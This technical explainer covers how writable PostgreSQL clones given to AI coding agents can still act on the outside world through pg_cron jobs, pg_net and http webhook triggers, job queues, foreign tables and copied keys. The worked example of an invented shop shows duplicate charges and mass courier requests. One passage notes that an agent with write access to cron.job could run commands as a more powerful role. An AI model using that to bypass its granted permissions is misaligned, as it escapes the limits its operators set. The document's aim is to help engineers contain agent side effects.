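# Side effects that escape from database clones through jobs, webhooks and copied credentials

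## What a database clone copies and how it can act on the outside world

A database clone is a writable copy of a live database. Developers make clones to test changes on realistic data. They can rewrite a million rows or delete a table in the clone without changing the tables that customers depend on. Engineers use "production" to mean the live database and the services and customers connected to it.

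A clone has its own storage, so writing to its tables doesn't change production's. But a database server can also run scheduled jobs, send HTTP requests (the messages that web services exchange), receive changes from other databases and write to remote systems, and a clone of the server may be able to do the same. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can do all four, and many of the companies that now sell quick clones to builders of AI agents run it. When a clone causes a change outside itself, such as an email, a card charge or a write to another database, that change is a side effect.

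### Why agents get clones

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands itself. The hosting company Upsun argues for giving it a copy of the whole system. An agent needs write access to do more than suggest a fix. It can then apply a migration (a script that changes the structure of the tables), run the tests, see what broke and try again. Narrowing the agent's permissions doesn't make this safe by itself, because every permitted action still runs on the live system. The agent's mistakes do less harm on a copy that can be thrown away.

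Agent builders already work this way at some scale. *The Hidden Ops Layer of Agent Platforms* (Lowe, 2025) describes how Anything, a company whose agent builds applications and writes its own migrations, gives each session a fresh clone in about 200 milliseconds. The agent applies between one and twenty migrations to the clone, then the platform merges the result back and deletes the clone. A user can have four agents working in parallel. Anything clones a development database, so less is at stake than with a copy of production. In its own engineering work, Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company, creates a separate clone of production for every request to its coding agents, according to the company's announcement of December 4, 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *Neon Release Notes*.

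Clones that are this easy to create also pile up. A month after launch, Lowe's team found 2,847 clones of one database where there should have been two, because sessions had crashed before deleting their clones. The team treated this as a housekeeping problem and added a 24-hour expiry. The problem would be more serious for clones that can act on the outside world, since a forgotten clone can keep acting for as long as its server runs.

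### Four parts of a database that matter here

A transaction is a group of statements that the server applies as a whole or not at all. If one statement fails, or the client asks for a rollback, the server restores the tables to how they were. A rollback undoes only changes to data stored in the database, so it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when a statement inserts, updates or deletes rows in a table, or empties it. Whoever writes the statement may not know the trigger exists. PostgreSQL also has event triggers, which respond to changes to the database's structure. Neon suggests using them to send a Slack alert or call an outside service whenever someone creates, alters or drops a table. With such a trigger in place, an agent can set off a message just by adding a column.

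An extension is an add-on that gives PostgreSQL new functions, data types or processes. Some extensions are designed to communicate with systems outside the database, such as pg_net, which sends HTTP requests.

A background worker is a process that the database server starts by itself and that runs without a client connection. According to *Background Worker Processes*, a chapter of the official PostgreSQL manual, these workers can connect to databases and run transactions much as an ordinary client would. PostgreSQL uses them for replication, and extensions can add their own. For example, Citus Data's *pg_cron* extension adds a job scheduler whose worker reads its list of jobs from a table, so copying the data also copies the jobs.

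### Three kinds of copy

A physical copy reproduces the database's files. PostgreSQL's standard tool for this, *pg_basebackup*, copies everything that one server manages and cannot select individual databases or tables. Hosting companies let customers make such copies at the click of a button. At Tiger Data, for example, a "fork" restores a backup and then replays the log of later changes, and it differs from the original only in the administrator's password. A physical copy also includes things its owner may have forgotten, such as an extension installed three years ago.

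A branch is a clone that uses copy-on-write, which means it shares storage with its parent and stores only later changes. Databricks' *Branches* illustrates this with three blocks of data, A, B and C. A new branch contains only pointers to the parent's three blocks. When someone changes B on the branch, the system writes a new block, B′, for the branch and leaves the parent's B unchanged. The branch and its parent still share A and C. Changing 1 GB on a branch of a 100 GB database takes about 1 GB of new storage, and creating a branch is equally quick whatever the size of the database.

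Neon's *Protected branches* explains that a new branch includes all the parent's databases and roles (PostgreSQL's word for accounts), and that by default the roles keep the parent's passwords. Neon generates new passwords only when the owner has marked the parent as protected. Databricks has the same default and exception.

Server settings are separate from the copied data because each branch runs on its own compute, the machine and server process that execute its queries. According to Neon's *The pg_cron extension*, a user has to change a setting on that compute and restart it before using pg_cron. PlanetScale's *Extensions* describes a similar procedure, in which the user enables the scheduler for a particular branch. A branch may well hold the complete list of jobs, then, without a worker to run them. That would be a lucky result of how the service separates storage from compute, and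 nobody should rely on it without checking that branch's settings.

Some branches now contain more than a database. Neon's *We're building backends* describes branching an application's functions, files and sign-in system together with its tables, with each branch running its own copy of the functions at its own web address. This gives the agent a more realistic place to work, but it also means the copy contains more components that can act on the outside world.

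A logical dump is a copy written out as SQL statements and data. (SQL is the language programs use to query and change a database.) PostgreSQL's *pg_dump* writes out a single database this way and omits the roles, which belong to the server as a whole. *pg_dumpall* covers every database on the server and includes the roles. A dump does nothing until someone loads it, so an engineer can first open the file, find the statement that creates a trigger, and delete it. However, dumping, transferring and restoring all take longer as the database grows, and the copy needs as much storage as the original.

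| | Physical copy | Branch | Logical dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table data | Yes, for every database on the server | Yes, shared with the parent until it changes | Yes, one database at a time with pg_dump |
| Triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes, as statements that an engineer can remove |
| Extensions | Yes, with their tables | Yes, with their tables | As commands to install them on the new server |
| Roles | Yes | Yes, by default with the same passwords on Neon and Databricks | Only with pg_dumpall |
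| Server settings | Those in the copied files, unless the hosting service applies its own | Belong to the branch's compute | No server configuration files |
| Encryption keys | Depends on the service; Supabase copies its root key | Keys in the tables come along; other keys depend on the service | Keys in the tables come along; Supabase's root key does not |

The quick cloning methods therefore copy the most and leave the least opportunity to inspect the contents first. An agent platform that needs a clone in 200 milliseconds doesn't have time to review a dump.

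### "Completely independent"

Supabase, another PostgreSQL hosting company, lets customers clone a project by restoring its backup into a new one. According to Supabase's *Restore to a new project*, the clone includes the tables and their data, the roles and permissions, the application's user accounts with their hashed passwords, and the encryption root key, which keeps stored secrets readable. It does not include uploaded files, API keys or the small server programs that Supabase calls Edge Functions.

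The same page describes new projects as "completely independent of their source" and free for the customer to modify. It also warns that the restore copies the entire database, including any enabled extensions that carry out external operations. Their jobs start running as soon as the restore completes, and the customer cannot exclude or pause them beforehand.

Both statements are correct. The new project's storage is independent, so no write to it changes a row in the old one. The warning is about the new project's effects on the outside world, which separate storage does not prevent. A customer who stopped reading at "independent" would reasonably conclude that the clone was harmless. The page's checklist adds to the confusion because it lists "database extensions and settings" among the items that need manual reconfiguration, which could suggest that extensions arrive switched off. The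 warning is the more specific of the two passages and the safer one to use for planning.

Supabase recommends a logical restore for customers who want to inspect a copy and remove its scheduled jobs, webhook triggers and connections to outside systems before any of these run. Customers have to do this work manually. The restore also doesn't include the root key, so encrypted secrets stay unreadable unless the customer moves the key separately. This is arguably a benefit for a test copy, because its jobs can't use passwords they can't decrypt, though Supabase presents it as a drawback.

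The lack of a pause before the clone starts comes more from the automated service than from physical copying. Someone who runs pg_basebackup by hand gets a directory of files, and nothing happens until somebody starts a server on them. Supabase's restore creates the copy and starts it in one operation, which leaves no time to edit the configuration first.

Other vendors make similar promises about storage. Databricks explains isolation only in terms of data, structure and roles, then tells developers that they can experiment on a branch without any risk to production. Upsun claims that a cloned environment cannot touch production, but it is more careful, adding that third-party services remain external and that customers still have to manage the credentials for them.

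### What a side effect needs

A clone needs three things to cause a side effect in an outside system: something that acts, whether a scheduled job, a trigger or a statement from the agent; a network route to that system; and an address or credential that the system accepts. Removing any one of them prevents the side effect.

A single database row can hold both the address of an outside service and the credential needed to call it. According to *Schedules*, part of the documentation for the InsForge backend platform, a scheduled job consists of a timetable, a target web address and a set of HTTP headers, which usually carry the password or key. InsForge encrypts the headers when a user creates the job. At each scheduled time, a function in the database decrypts them and makes the call. A clone that can still decrypt the headers needs only a running scheduler and outbound network access to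 make the same call.

Restricting a clone's incoming traffic does not restrict its outgoing traffic. Neon's IP Allow feature, for instance, only controls which addresses may connect to a branch. Limiting outgoing connections requires an egress rule, a network rule that decides which outside addresses the clone may contact. Upsun restricts traffic within an environment by default, so two containers have no route between them unless the configuration file declares one.

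Neon creates new passwords for branches of a protected parent, so nobody can use a branch's password to log in to production. This doesn't change a payment company's key stored in a table, because the storage system treats that key like any other value in a row. Upsun generates new database credentials for each environment, and these work nowhere else, but it cannot do the same for keys that another company issued. Some outside systems require no credentials. A webhook, which is an HTTP request sent to a fixed address when an event happens, may go to a receiver that accepts requests from anyone who has the address, so replacing the keys in the clone would not stop it.

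Side effects also differ in when they can begin. Scheduled jobs and subscriptions, the stored definitions by which one database receives changes from another (the publisher), need no write to start. Both can start with the server, before the agent has connected, so instructions to the agent and limits on its role come too late to stop them from starting. Triggers, foreign tables and function calls have effects only when a statement runs. A foreign table is a local table name for rows stored in another system, so writing to it changes that system. Even a query that changes no table in the clone can have an outside effect if it calls a function that sends a request.

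Some services are designed not to start everything in a clone at once. Neon's triggers, a beta feature separate from PostgreSQL's triggers, run an application's functions on a schedule. According to Neon's *Update a trigger*, when someone edits an inherited schedule on a child branch, it remains disabled unless the request explicitly enables it, whereas Supabase's restore has the opposite default.

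### An invented shop

This example uses an invented online shop with ordinary parts. Its PostgreSQL database has five connections to the outside.

| Part of the database | What starts it | What it can do outside |
|---|---|---|
| Billing job | The clock, every minute | Charge customers' cards through a payment company |
| Order webhook | A new or changed row in the `orders` table | Ask a courier to collect a parcel |
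| Stock subscription | The start of the server | Connect to the live stock database and disturb the feed that production relies on |
| Foreign table `shipments` | Any statement that uses it | Add, change or delete rows in the warehouse's live system |
| Stored payment key | Whoever reads it and uses it | Charge cards directly |

Suppose the shop makes a physical copy of its database as it stood at 10:00:30, when invoice 1001 was still unpaid. At 10:01 the billing job in production charges the customer and marks the invoice as paid. The restore finishes at 10:12. Invoice 1001 is still unpaid in the clone, because the clone has separate storage and production's update never reached it. Because of this separation, the clone's billing job finds the invoice at 10:13, before any agent has connected, and charges the customer a second time unless the payment company recognises the request as a repeat.

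At 10:20 an agent starts the seemingly harmless task of adding a gift-note column to `orders` and filling it in for 40,000 old orders. The webhook trigger runs once for each changed row, so the courier receives 40,000 requests. The agent then tests a clean-up script that deletes old rows from `shipments`. `shipments` looks like any other table in SQL, but the script deletes the rows from the warehouse.

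Switching off the billing job would have prevented the second charge, but an agent that found the payment key could still have used it. Replacing the key with a dummy value would have prevented charges by both the job and an agent, but not the effects on the courier or the warehouse. An egress rule that blocked every outside address would have prevented all of these effects, provided it also covered the shop's internal network, where the stock database and the warehouse system may well be.

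## Scheduled jobs and queued tasks that run in the clone

In the invented shop, the billing job charged a customer a minute after the restore finished, before anyone had connected to the clone. On PostgreSQL, such jobs often run through the pg_cron extension. Citus Data lists 15 large hosting services, 14 of which support it. Many applications also keep a queue of one-off tasks, such as emails to send, in an ordinary table. Copying the database copies both, but the scheduled jobs can start by themselves, while the queued tasks don't run until a program reads them from the table.

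### From a table row to a running command

pg_cron keeps its jobs in a table called `cron.job`. Each row contains a timetable, an SQL command, the host and port to connect to, a database, a user name and a flag called `active`. A job gets from that row to a result as follows:

1. When the server starts, it loads the extensions named in the setting `shared_preload_libraries`. If pg_cron is among them, it starts a background worker, the scheduler.
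2. The scheduler connects to the database named in `cron.database_name`, which is `postgres` by default, and reads `cron.job`.
3. It then checks about once a second which jobs are due.
4. For each due job it opens an ordinary client connection to the host and port in the row, logs in as the user in the row, and sends the command. If an administrator has turned on `cron.use_background_workers`, it starts another worker inside the same server instead.
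5. It records the outcome in a second table, `cron.job_run_details`.

In the copy of Citus Data's *pg_cron.c* (2016) included in Apache Cloudberry, a database derived from PostgreSQL, the pg_cron scheduler restarts its clock whenever the server starts. It doesn't make up for runs it missed while the server was off, so a clone made from last night's backup won't run a whole night's jobs at once. Jobs timed by the minute wait for the next full minute, while jobs scheduled with `@reboot` start immediately. For a job that repeats every few seconds, the first interval begins when pg_cron first reads the job, according to a comment in the code.

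A job's command can be any SQL that the job's user has permission to run. Many jobs only delete old log entries or refresh a summary table, which does no harm outside the clone. Others call a function that sends an HTTP request or writes to another database. Telling them apart requires reading each job's command. If the command calls a procedure, such as `CALL process_updates()`, the procedure has to be read too.

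### Standby servers and promotion

A hot standby is a second server that continuously replays production's log of changes and answers only read queries. If production fails, an administrator promotes the standby, so that it accepts writes and takes production's place. According to Citus Data, pg_cron runs no jobs on a hot standby but starts automatically when someone promotes the standby.

This is sensible behaviour for a failover. The standby has an exact copy of `cron.job`, so if it ran the jobs too, each one would run twice. It also couldn't record the results, because it can't write to its own tables. After promotion it has to take over the jobs, preferably without an administrator having to remember to start them during an outage.

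However, promoting a standby is also a convenient way to make a clone, since the standby already holds current data. pg_cron cannot distinguish this from a failover. A standby that has run no jobs for months will start every active job once promoted, so its earlier inactivity does not show how the clone will behave. Routine upgrades once caused a similar problem. Citus Data's *Releases* records that version 1.1.3 fixed a bug that made pg_cron run during `pg_upgrade`, PostgreSQL's tool for moving a database to a new major version.

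pg_cron does promise that each job will run at most once per scheduled time, but the promise only covers a single scheduler. Sunder, in *Enhanced Cron Job Resilience With pg_cron in YugabyteDB*, describes what happened when engineers brought the extension to YugabyteDB, a PostgreSQL-compatible database that runs on several machines at once. Without changes, every machine would have run every job. The engineers solved this by having the machines elect one of their number to run the jobs. Production and its clone hold no such election, so each runs the full list.

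### Jobs that connect back to production

pg_cron, Citus Data's job scheduler for PostgreSQL, stores each job's host in the `nodename` column of `cron.job`. If that column contains production's address, a clone's scheduler will try to run the job on production, because pg_cron connects to the host and port in the row without checking whether they belong to its own server. If the connection succeeds, production executes the command twice each time the job is due, once for its own scheduler and once for the clone's.

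Most rows contain `localhost`, which means "this machine", but someone fixing a connection problem may replace it with a real address. In a 2023 thread on PostgreSQL's general mailing list, *PG_Cron - Error Message Connection failed*, Jorge suggested using the address the server listens on. That is reasonable advice for one server, but any later copy of the table will contain production's address.

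`localhost` isn't always safe either. If production runs on port 5432 and a developer starts a clone on port 5433 of the same machine, the copied rows still contain `localhost` and 5432, which is production's address. A clone in its own container or on its own machine doesn't have this problem.

For the job to run, production also has to accept the connection. PostgreSQL's `pg_hba.conf` file lists who may connect, from where, and how they must authenticate. The scheduler supplies no password, so either production must trust connections from the scheduler's address or the clone's machine must have a password file (`.pgpass`) with a valid entry. Citus Data suggests both as ways to get jobs to start, and if the clone is on the same machine as production, the first may well let its jobs connect.

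In background-worker mode, the scheduler ignores `nodename` and the port, so the command always runs in the clone. Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL runs jobs this way, and customers cannot change the mode, according to AWS's *Scheduling maintenance with the PostgreSQL pg_cron extension*. On other servers, the two columns are worth listing before anyone trusts a clone.

### Four ways to switch the jobs off

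| Switch | Effect | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave pg_cron out of `shared_preload_libraries` | No scheduler starts | At server start | A running server needs a restart |
| Set `cron.launch_active_jobs` to off | The scheduler starts no jobs | When the server reloads its settings | On by default, so a missing setting means that jobs run |
| Point `cron.database_name` at a database without jobs | The scheduler has no jobs to read | At server start | The default, `postgres`, may be where the jobs are |
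| Set `active` to false on a job | The scheduler skips that job | After the row changes | Covers one job at a time, and new jobs are active |

An administrator who controls the clone's configuration can change server settings before the clone first starts. The `active` flag, however, is stored in the database, so nobody can change it in the clone until the clone is running. Changing it in production before the copy would stop production's own job.

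A cleanup script that uses the flag can also miss jobs, because pg_cron uses row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that hides rows from users who shouldn't see them. Ordinary users can see and change only their own jobs, so a script that logs in as one can deactivate every job it finds and finish without an error while other users' jobs keep running. The script needs to run as a superuser or as a role with the `bypassrls` attribute.

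AWS advises against granting direct write access to `cron.job`, because a user could change the user name in a row and run commands with the rights of `rds_superuser`, the most powerful role that RDS gives customers. An agent with that access could bypass the limits on its own role.

The hosting companies differ in how many of these switches they give the customer:

- **Neon.** Customers can set only `cron.database_name` themselves, through Neon's API. Neon manages the other pg_cron settings, so turning off `cron.launch_active_jobs` takes a support ticket.
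- **PlanetScale.** On the dashboard screen where customers enable pg_cron for a branch, PlanetScale offers both `cron.launch_active_jobs` and `cron.database_name`. Changes to the extension require a restart.
- **Amazon RDS.** Customers put `shared_preload_libraries` in a parameter group, a named set of server settings. AWS doesn't list `cron.launch_active_jobs` among the parameters for pg_cron. The surest method is to start the clone with a parameter group that leaves the extension out.
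- **Supabase.** Because the restore leaves no pause before the jobs start, customers can only deactivate or remove them afterwards, or use a logical restore.

PlanetScale's arrangement suits disposable clones best because one switch covers all jobs and customers can use it themselves. Requiring a support ticket doesn't work for a platform that creates a clone for each agent session.

Neon doesn't say whether a new branch starts with its parent's `cron.database_name`, which it describes as a setting of one particular compute. Every branch has its own compute, so a new branch probably starts without the setting. Querying `pg_stat_activity`, PostgreSQL's list of running processes, on a new branch will show whether the scheduler is running, since it appears there as "pg_cron scheduler".

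Neon's computes go idle, and pg_cron runs only while a compute is active. An agent's first query wakes the compute, so if the branch has a working scheduler, its jobs start just as the agent begins work. A branch that ran no jobs overnight may therefore start running them when somebody uses it.

### Logical dumps carry the jobs too

A logical dump contains the jobs unless somebody edits them out. Early versions of pg_cron had a bug that left `cron.job` out of `pg_dump` output, which Citus Data fixed in version 1.2.0. Engineers who remember the old behaviour may still expect dumps to omit the jobs.

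Whether a dump includes the pg_cron jobs depends on where the extension is installed. A server can have pg_cron in only one database, often `postgres`. If pg_cron is in `postgres` and the shop's data is in a database called `shop`, a `pg_dump` of `shop` omits the jobs, but `pg_dumpall` includes them.

Loading a dump into a server with a running scheduler can start the jobs without a restart. The table listing that Sunder reproduces shows a trigger on `cron.job` that runs after every insert, update or delete and marks the scheduler's cached job list as out of date. The scheduler then rereads the table, so removing the job rows from the dump is safer than deleting them after the load.

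### The race between startup and cleanup

Many teams clean a clone with a script that runs after the server starts. The scheduler starts with the server, so the jobs are live for a short time before the script finishes.

Suppose a job runs at the start of every minute, and cleanup finishes 15 seconds after the clone's scheduler starts. If the clone starts at 10:12:20, cleanup finishes at 10:12:35 and the job never runs. If it starts at 10:12:50, the job runs at 10:13:00, five seconds before cleanup finishes. The job runs before cleanup finishes whenever the clone starts in the last 15 seconds of a minute, which has a 1 in 4 chance of happening if the clone starts at a random moment.

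A team that creates 200 clones a day should therefore expect about 200 × 1/4 = 50 stray runs a day. On most days the number will fall between 38 and 62. For a platform that makes a clone for every agent session, 200 clones a day isn't many.

For other schedules too, the chance that a job runs before cleanup finishes is the cleanup time divided by the gap between runs, as long as cleanup takes less time than the gap.

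| Timetable | Chance of a run within 15 seconds | Expected stray runs from 200 clones a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1 in 4 | 50 |
| Every 5 minutes | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Every hour | 1 in 240 | Just under 1 |
| Every day | 1 in 5,760 | About 1 a month |
| Every 10 seconds | Certain | 200 |
| `@reboot` | Certain | 200 |

The jobs in the last two rows run regardless of the time of day. A job scheduled every ten seconds runs ten seconds after the scheduler first reads it, and an `@reboot` job runs straight away.

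Rare jobs can also be much riskier than the table suggests, because real clones often don't start at random moments. If a nightly restore begins at midnight and the server usually comes up at about 00:29:50, a daily job set for 00:30 would run in the clone nearly every night.

AWS describes a similar race in normal use. To schedule a job for a second database on RDS, an administrator first creates the job and then edits its `database` column. If the job comes due between the two steps and its user has permission in the wrong database, it runs there.

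A faster script makes stray runs less frequent, but even if cleanup took 3 seconds instead of 15, the every-minute job would still run about 10 times a day across 200 clones. That hardly matters for a job that refreshes a report, but a single run of the shop's billing job could charge every customer whose invoice was unpaid at the time of the copy. Deactivating a job can cancel a run in progress, but the payment company will already have received any requests that the run sent. The scheduler has to be off when the server first starts to eliminate the race between the script and the job.

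### Job queues kept in ordinary tables

When a customer places an order, an application usually writes a database row describing the confirmation email, and a separate worker process sends it later so the customer doesn't have to wait. pg-boss for Node.js, Solid Queue for Ruby on Rails and Oban for Elixir all keep their task queues in database tables.

*Transactionally Staged Job Drains in Postgres* explains why developers like this design. If the application writes the order and the task in the same transaction, no worker can see the task before the order exists. If the transaction fails, neither is saved. With a queue outside the database, a worker may pick up a task too early, or the application may crash after saving the order but before queuing the email.

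Unlike pg_cron, which runs inside the database server, the worker that runs queued tasks is part of the application. A clone therefore sends nothing, however many queued tasks it contains, as long as only an agent running SQL connects to it. If the agent also starts the application to test a change, the tasks may run, because the command that starts a development copy often starts the workers too.

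Suppose the shop queues 1,200 invoice emails at 01:55, and its worker sends 100 a minute. The backup captures the database at 02:00, when the worker has sent 500 emails and 700 are still waiting. By 02:07 production has sent the rest. At 09:30 a developer restores the backup and starts the application with its worker. The worker finds 700 emails marked as waiting and sends them, so 700 customers receive a second copy of their invoice.

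The clone's record was correct at 02:00, and production recorded the later emails only in its own tables, so nothing has malfunctioned. An older backup isn't necessarily worse, because the severity depends on how many tasks were waiting at the moment of the copy. A backup taken in the middle of a large mailing is therefore a bad one to clone.

Tasks with a future date cause a different kind of repeat. If the queue holds a reminder for Friday and the clone's worker is still running then, production and the clone will both send it. Interrupted tasks can repeat too. *Transactionally Staged Job Drains in Postgres* describes a staging design in which a process moves tasks from a table to a separate store, such as Redis, and deletes the rows only after handing them over. If the process crashes after the handover but before the deletion, it sends the same tasks again. Developers who use such a queue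 should already expect occasional duplicates, though probably not 700 at once.

With the staging design, a cloned application that still has the address of production's Redis store will put old tasks into production's queue. Production's workers will then run them with production's credentials, even if the clone's workers are switched off.

Some job libraries include a scheduler that runs tasks it missed. The Erlang library shigoto checks its timetables every minute and, when it starts, catches up on any intervals missed since the last run. If the record of that last run comes from a 02:00 backup and the application starts at 09:30, an hourly task runs seven times to catch up, for 03:00 to 09:00, although production has already done those runs. shigoto also takes a database lock so that only one machine checks the timetables at a time, but PostgreSQL keeps such locks within one server, so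 production's lock has no effect on a clone.

### A question from a Neon user

In *Preventing production data from scheduling application workflows on preview branch*, Neon customer helpful-purple describes this problem in an application whose users define their own workflows. The application's own scheduler reads the users' settings from the database at a fixed interval and starts whatever is due. Branching copies those settings, so the scheduler in a preview environment (a temporary copy of the application for testing a change) would start real users' workflows. These would then fail because the credentials are in a separate store that the preview can't read.

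The customer considered three remedies but got no reply. The deployment pipeline could delete the copied schedules right after creating a branch, but a branch created by hand in Neon's console would skip that step. Row-level security could hide the production rows from the role that the preview uses, though the customer wasn't sure how to configure it. Finally, the scheduler's query could select only test data.

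Row-level security looks like the strongest of the three, because its rules are stored in the database and copied with every branch, however the branch is created. The preview must log in with the restricted role, though, because a superuser or a role with `bypassrls` would still see every row. The query filter covers only the code that uses it. A simpler fourth option is to start the scheduler only where the deployment's own configuration turns it on. If someone forgets that setting in a preview, a test doesn't run, but users aren't affected.

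### Schedulers that stay off in a copy

Some hosting platforms take this last approach for code they run themselves. According to Netlify's *Scheduled functions*, the web hosting company runs scheduled functions automatically only for the published version of a site. A developer can still start one by hand in a preview or branch version.

Neon introduced Function Triggers in 2026. According to Neon, they can run application functions on a schedule or in response to a file upload. A child branch inherits them, but they likewise stay disabled there until someone enables them.

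pg_cron does the opposite. Its `active` flag is a value in a row, so a job that was active in production is active in the copy. A PostgreSQL server started from copied files has nothing that marks it as a copy, whereas Neon creates the branch itself and can treat inherited triggers differently. pg_cron's behaviour is the right one after a failover, when stopped jobs would be a fault.

Neon's default covers only inherited triggers. According to Neon's *Create a trigger*, a new trigger is enabled unless the request disables it, so one that an agent adds on a branch can run on schedule. Disabling a trigger doesn't cancel runs that Neon has already committed to deliver. A program can also run a branch's function by calling its web address, even if the function's trigger is disabled.

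Neon now recommends Function Triggers over pg_cron for most scheduled work, partly because the triggers fire even when the database's compute is idle. A pg_cron job on a forgotten branch stops when the compute is suspended, but a trigger that an agent enabled for a test and never turned off will keep calling its function.

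## Triggers that send HTTP requests when the clone is written to

Unlike a scheduled job, a trigger that sends HTTP requests does nothing until somebody writes to its table, but agents are given clones so that they can write to tables. In the invented shop, filling in one new column sent 40,000 requests to the courier.

PostgreSQL cannot send HTTP requests by itself, so these triggers rely on an extension. pg_net, which Supabase develops, queues each request, and a background worker sends it shortly after the transaction commits, so a rollback cancels it. The http extension sends the request immediately and makes the SQL statement wait for the reply, which means the request has already gone out by the time a transaction is rolled back.

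### One order update, step by step

Suppose an agent working in the clone marks order 20417 as ready for dispatch, and the shop's webhook uses pg_net.

1. The agent's `UPDATE` changes the row in the clone's own storage.
2. The trigger on `orders` runs its function, which packs the old and new versions of the row into a message.
3. The function calls `net.http_post`. This adds a row to the table `net.http_request_queue` with the address, the headers, the message and a time limit. Nothing has left the server yet.
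4. The agent's transaction commits, and the queue row becomes visible to other connections.
5. pg_net's background worker reads the row and sends the request.
6. The courier's live service receives the request and books a collection. The worker removes the row from the queue and saves the reply in `net._http_response`.

The agent sees only that one row has changed, as it would if the trigger didn't exist. According to Supabase's *pg_net*, the extension keeps replies in a table for six hours by default, so anyone who investigates the next morning will find no trace of the request there.

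The courier can't easily tell that the request came from a clone, because a Supabase webhook sends only the type of event, the names of the table and its schema (a named group of tables), and the new and old rows. New orders can cause worse confusion because the counters that number new rows are copied too. If the last order before the copy was 20500, the next order in both production and the clone will be 20501. A courier that files collections by order number may then overwrite a real customer's collection with a test one.

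### A Supabase webhook is a trigger

Supabase customers can create a webhook by filling in a form on the dashboard, so they may never see any SQL. Supabase's *Database Webhooks* explains that the feature is a convenient way of creating triggers that use pg_net. The shop's webhook would look like this:

```sql
create trigger courier_pickup
after insert or update on public.orders
for each row
execute function supabase_functions.http_request(
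  '<courier pickup address>',
  'POST',
  '{"Authorization": "Bearer <courier key>"}',
  '{}',
  '1000'
);
```

Other webhooks can use the same function with different arguments, which here are the address, the HTTP method, the headers, any extra parameters and a time limit in milliseconds. These arguments are part of the trigger's definition, so any copy that includes the trigger also includes the address and any key in the headers.

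Two scripts that leave a clone with the same data can send different numbers of requests. Supabase webhooks respond to inserts, updates and deletes but not to `TRUNCATE`, so emptying a table that has a delete webhook sends one request per row with `DELETE` and none with `TRUNCATE`. Adding a column with a default value doesn't run row triggers, but adding an empty column and filling it with `UPDATE` runs the table's update triggers for every row. PostgreSQL runs them even for rows whose values don't change, unless a trigger's condition excludes those rows.

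An agent can also set off triggers on tables its SQL doesn't name. A foreign key links rows in one table to rows in another, and it can be set to delete a customer's orders when the customer is deleted. Deleting a customer then also runs any delete triggers on `orders`.

### What a rollback can cancel

Developers and agents often test a risky statement by running it inside a transaction, checking the result and rolling back to discard the changes. They time an `UPDATE` the same way, because `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` executes the statement it measures and fires any triggers.

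If a transaction that fires a pg_net trigger is rolled back, no HTTP request is sent. pg_net queues requests in a table, so the rollback removes the new queue row along with the write that fired the trigger. The worker that sends the requests uses its own connection and never sees rows from a transaction that hasn't committed.

Before rolling back a trial change, an agent can read `net.http_request_queue`, if its role permits, to see how many requests a commit would send and where. An agent that skips this check learns only that its SQL works, and the requests go out when it later commits the same change in the clone.

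The http extension works differently. Its PGXN description, *PostgreSQL HTTP Client*, presents it as a way for a trigger to call a web service, either to get a result back or to make the service refresh itself. Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution, warns that the server process waits for the remote service inside the SQL statement and transaction. The courier therefore receives the request while the update is still running, and still sends a van if a rollback restores the order's old status.

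| Event | pg_net | http extension |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rolls back | Sends nothing | Has already sent the request |
| A later statement in the transaction fails | Sends nothing | Has already sent the request |
| The agent cancels a long update | Sends nothing | Has already sent some of the requests |
| The receiver is unreachable | The write succeeds, and pg_net records the error | The write fails unless the trigger's function handles the error |

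An agent might realistically cancel a long update. If each call through the http extension takes 100 milliseconds, the calls for a 50,000-row update take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, and the agent would probably assume that the statement had hung. If it cancels after a minute of calls, the courier has received about 600 requests, although the clone's table shows no change.

Testing a trigger inside a transaction and rolling back is safe with pg_net but not with the http extension. The source of the trigger's function usually shows which one it uses. `net.http_post` belongs to pg_net, while `http_post` or `http_get` without a schema prefix usually belongs to the http extension.

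### Requests that were waiting when the copy was made

Production's queue may hold unsent requests when the clone is made. If the clone included them, its worker would send them a second time, like the 700 invoice emails in the earlier example. pg_net mostly avoids this because its queue is an unlogged table.

PostgreSQL normally records each change in a log, which it uses to repair tables after a crash. It skips the log for unlogged tables, which makes them faster, but it can't repair them and empties them instead. PostgreSQL's *The Initialization Fork* explains that each unlogged table has an empty version on disk, which the server copies over the real one after a crash.

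A base backup made with `pg_basebackup` contains only the empty version of the unlogged queue table, although according to PostgreSQL, the contents of an unlogged table created during the backup may be included. The clone still starts with an empty queue, because recovery empties unlogged tables, as Steele (2017) pointed out in *PATCH* when proposing to leave them out of backups. A storage snapshot of a running server does capture the waiting requests. However, the copied files look like those of a server that crashed, so the clone goes through crash recovery when it starts and empties the queue. A promoted standby also starts with an empty queue, because production never sends it the contents of unlogged tables.

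Copying the files after a clean shutdown is the exception, because unlogged tables keep their rows through a clean shutdown, according to Atlas' *Unlogged Tables in PostgreSQL*. If an administrator stops production cleanly, copies its files and starts both servers, both may send any HTTP requests that were still waiting.

The queue should also be empty in a clone restored from a logical dump. For each extension, `pg_dump` writes a command to install it and leaves out the rows in its tables, unless the extension has marked them for inclusion, as pg_cron does with its jobs. Searching the dump for `http_request_queue` will confirm this.

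Teams that build their own queue in an unlogged table have less protection. `pg_dump` includes the table's rows unless it is run with `--no-unlogged-table-data`. Aurora PostgreSQL also preserves unlogged tables through crashes and failovers, according to AWS's *Working with unlogged tables in Aurora PostgreSQL*, so crash recovery can't be relied on to empty a queue in an Aurora clone.

Every kind of copy still includes the triggers. An empty queue in a new clone means there are no old requests to repeat, but the first committed change to `orders` will add a new one.

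Loading a data-only dump into a test database that already has the triggers fires them, because each loaded row counts as an insert. A developer who refreshes a test database this way with 50,000 production orders could send 50,000 requests. The `--disable-triggers` option of `pg_dump` prevents this for data-only dumps. Loading a complete dump doesn't fire the triggers, because `pg_dump` puts the commands that create them after the data.

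### A change to 50,000 rows

Suppose the agent updates 50,000 orders in one statement. A row-level trigger runs once per row, so the commit releases 50,000 requests at once. The worker takes them in batches of 200 by default, which makes 250 batches. Supabase says pg_net can reliably send up to 200 requests a second. At that rate, the queue takes 250 seconds to clear, or a little over four minutes.

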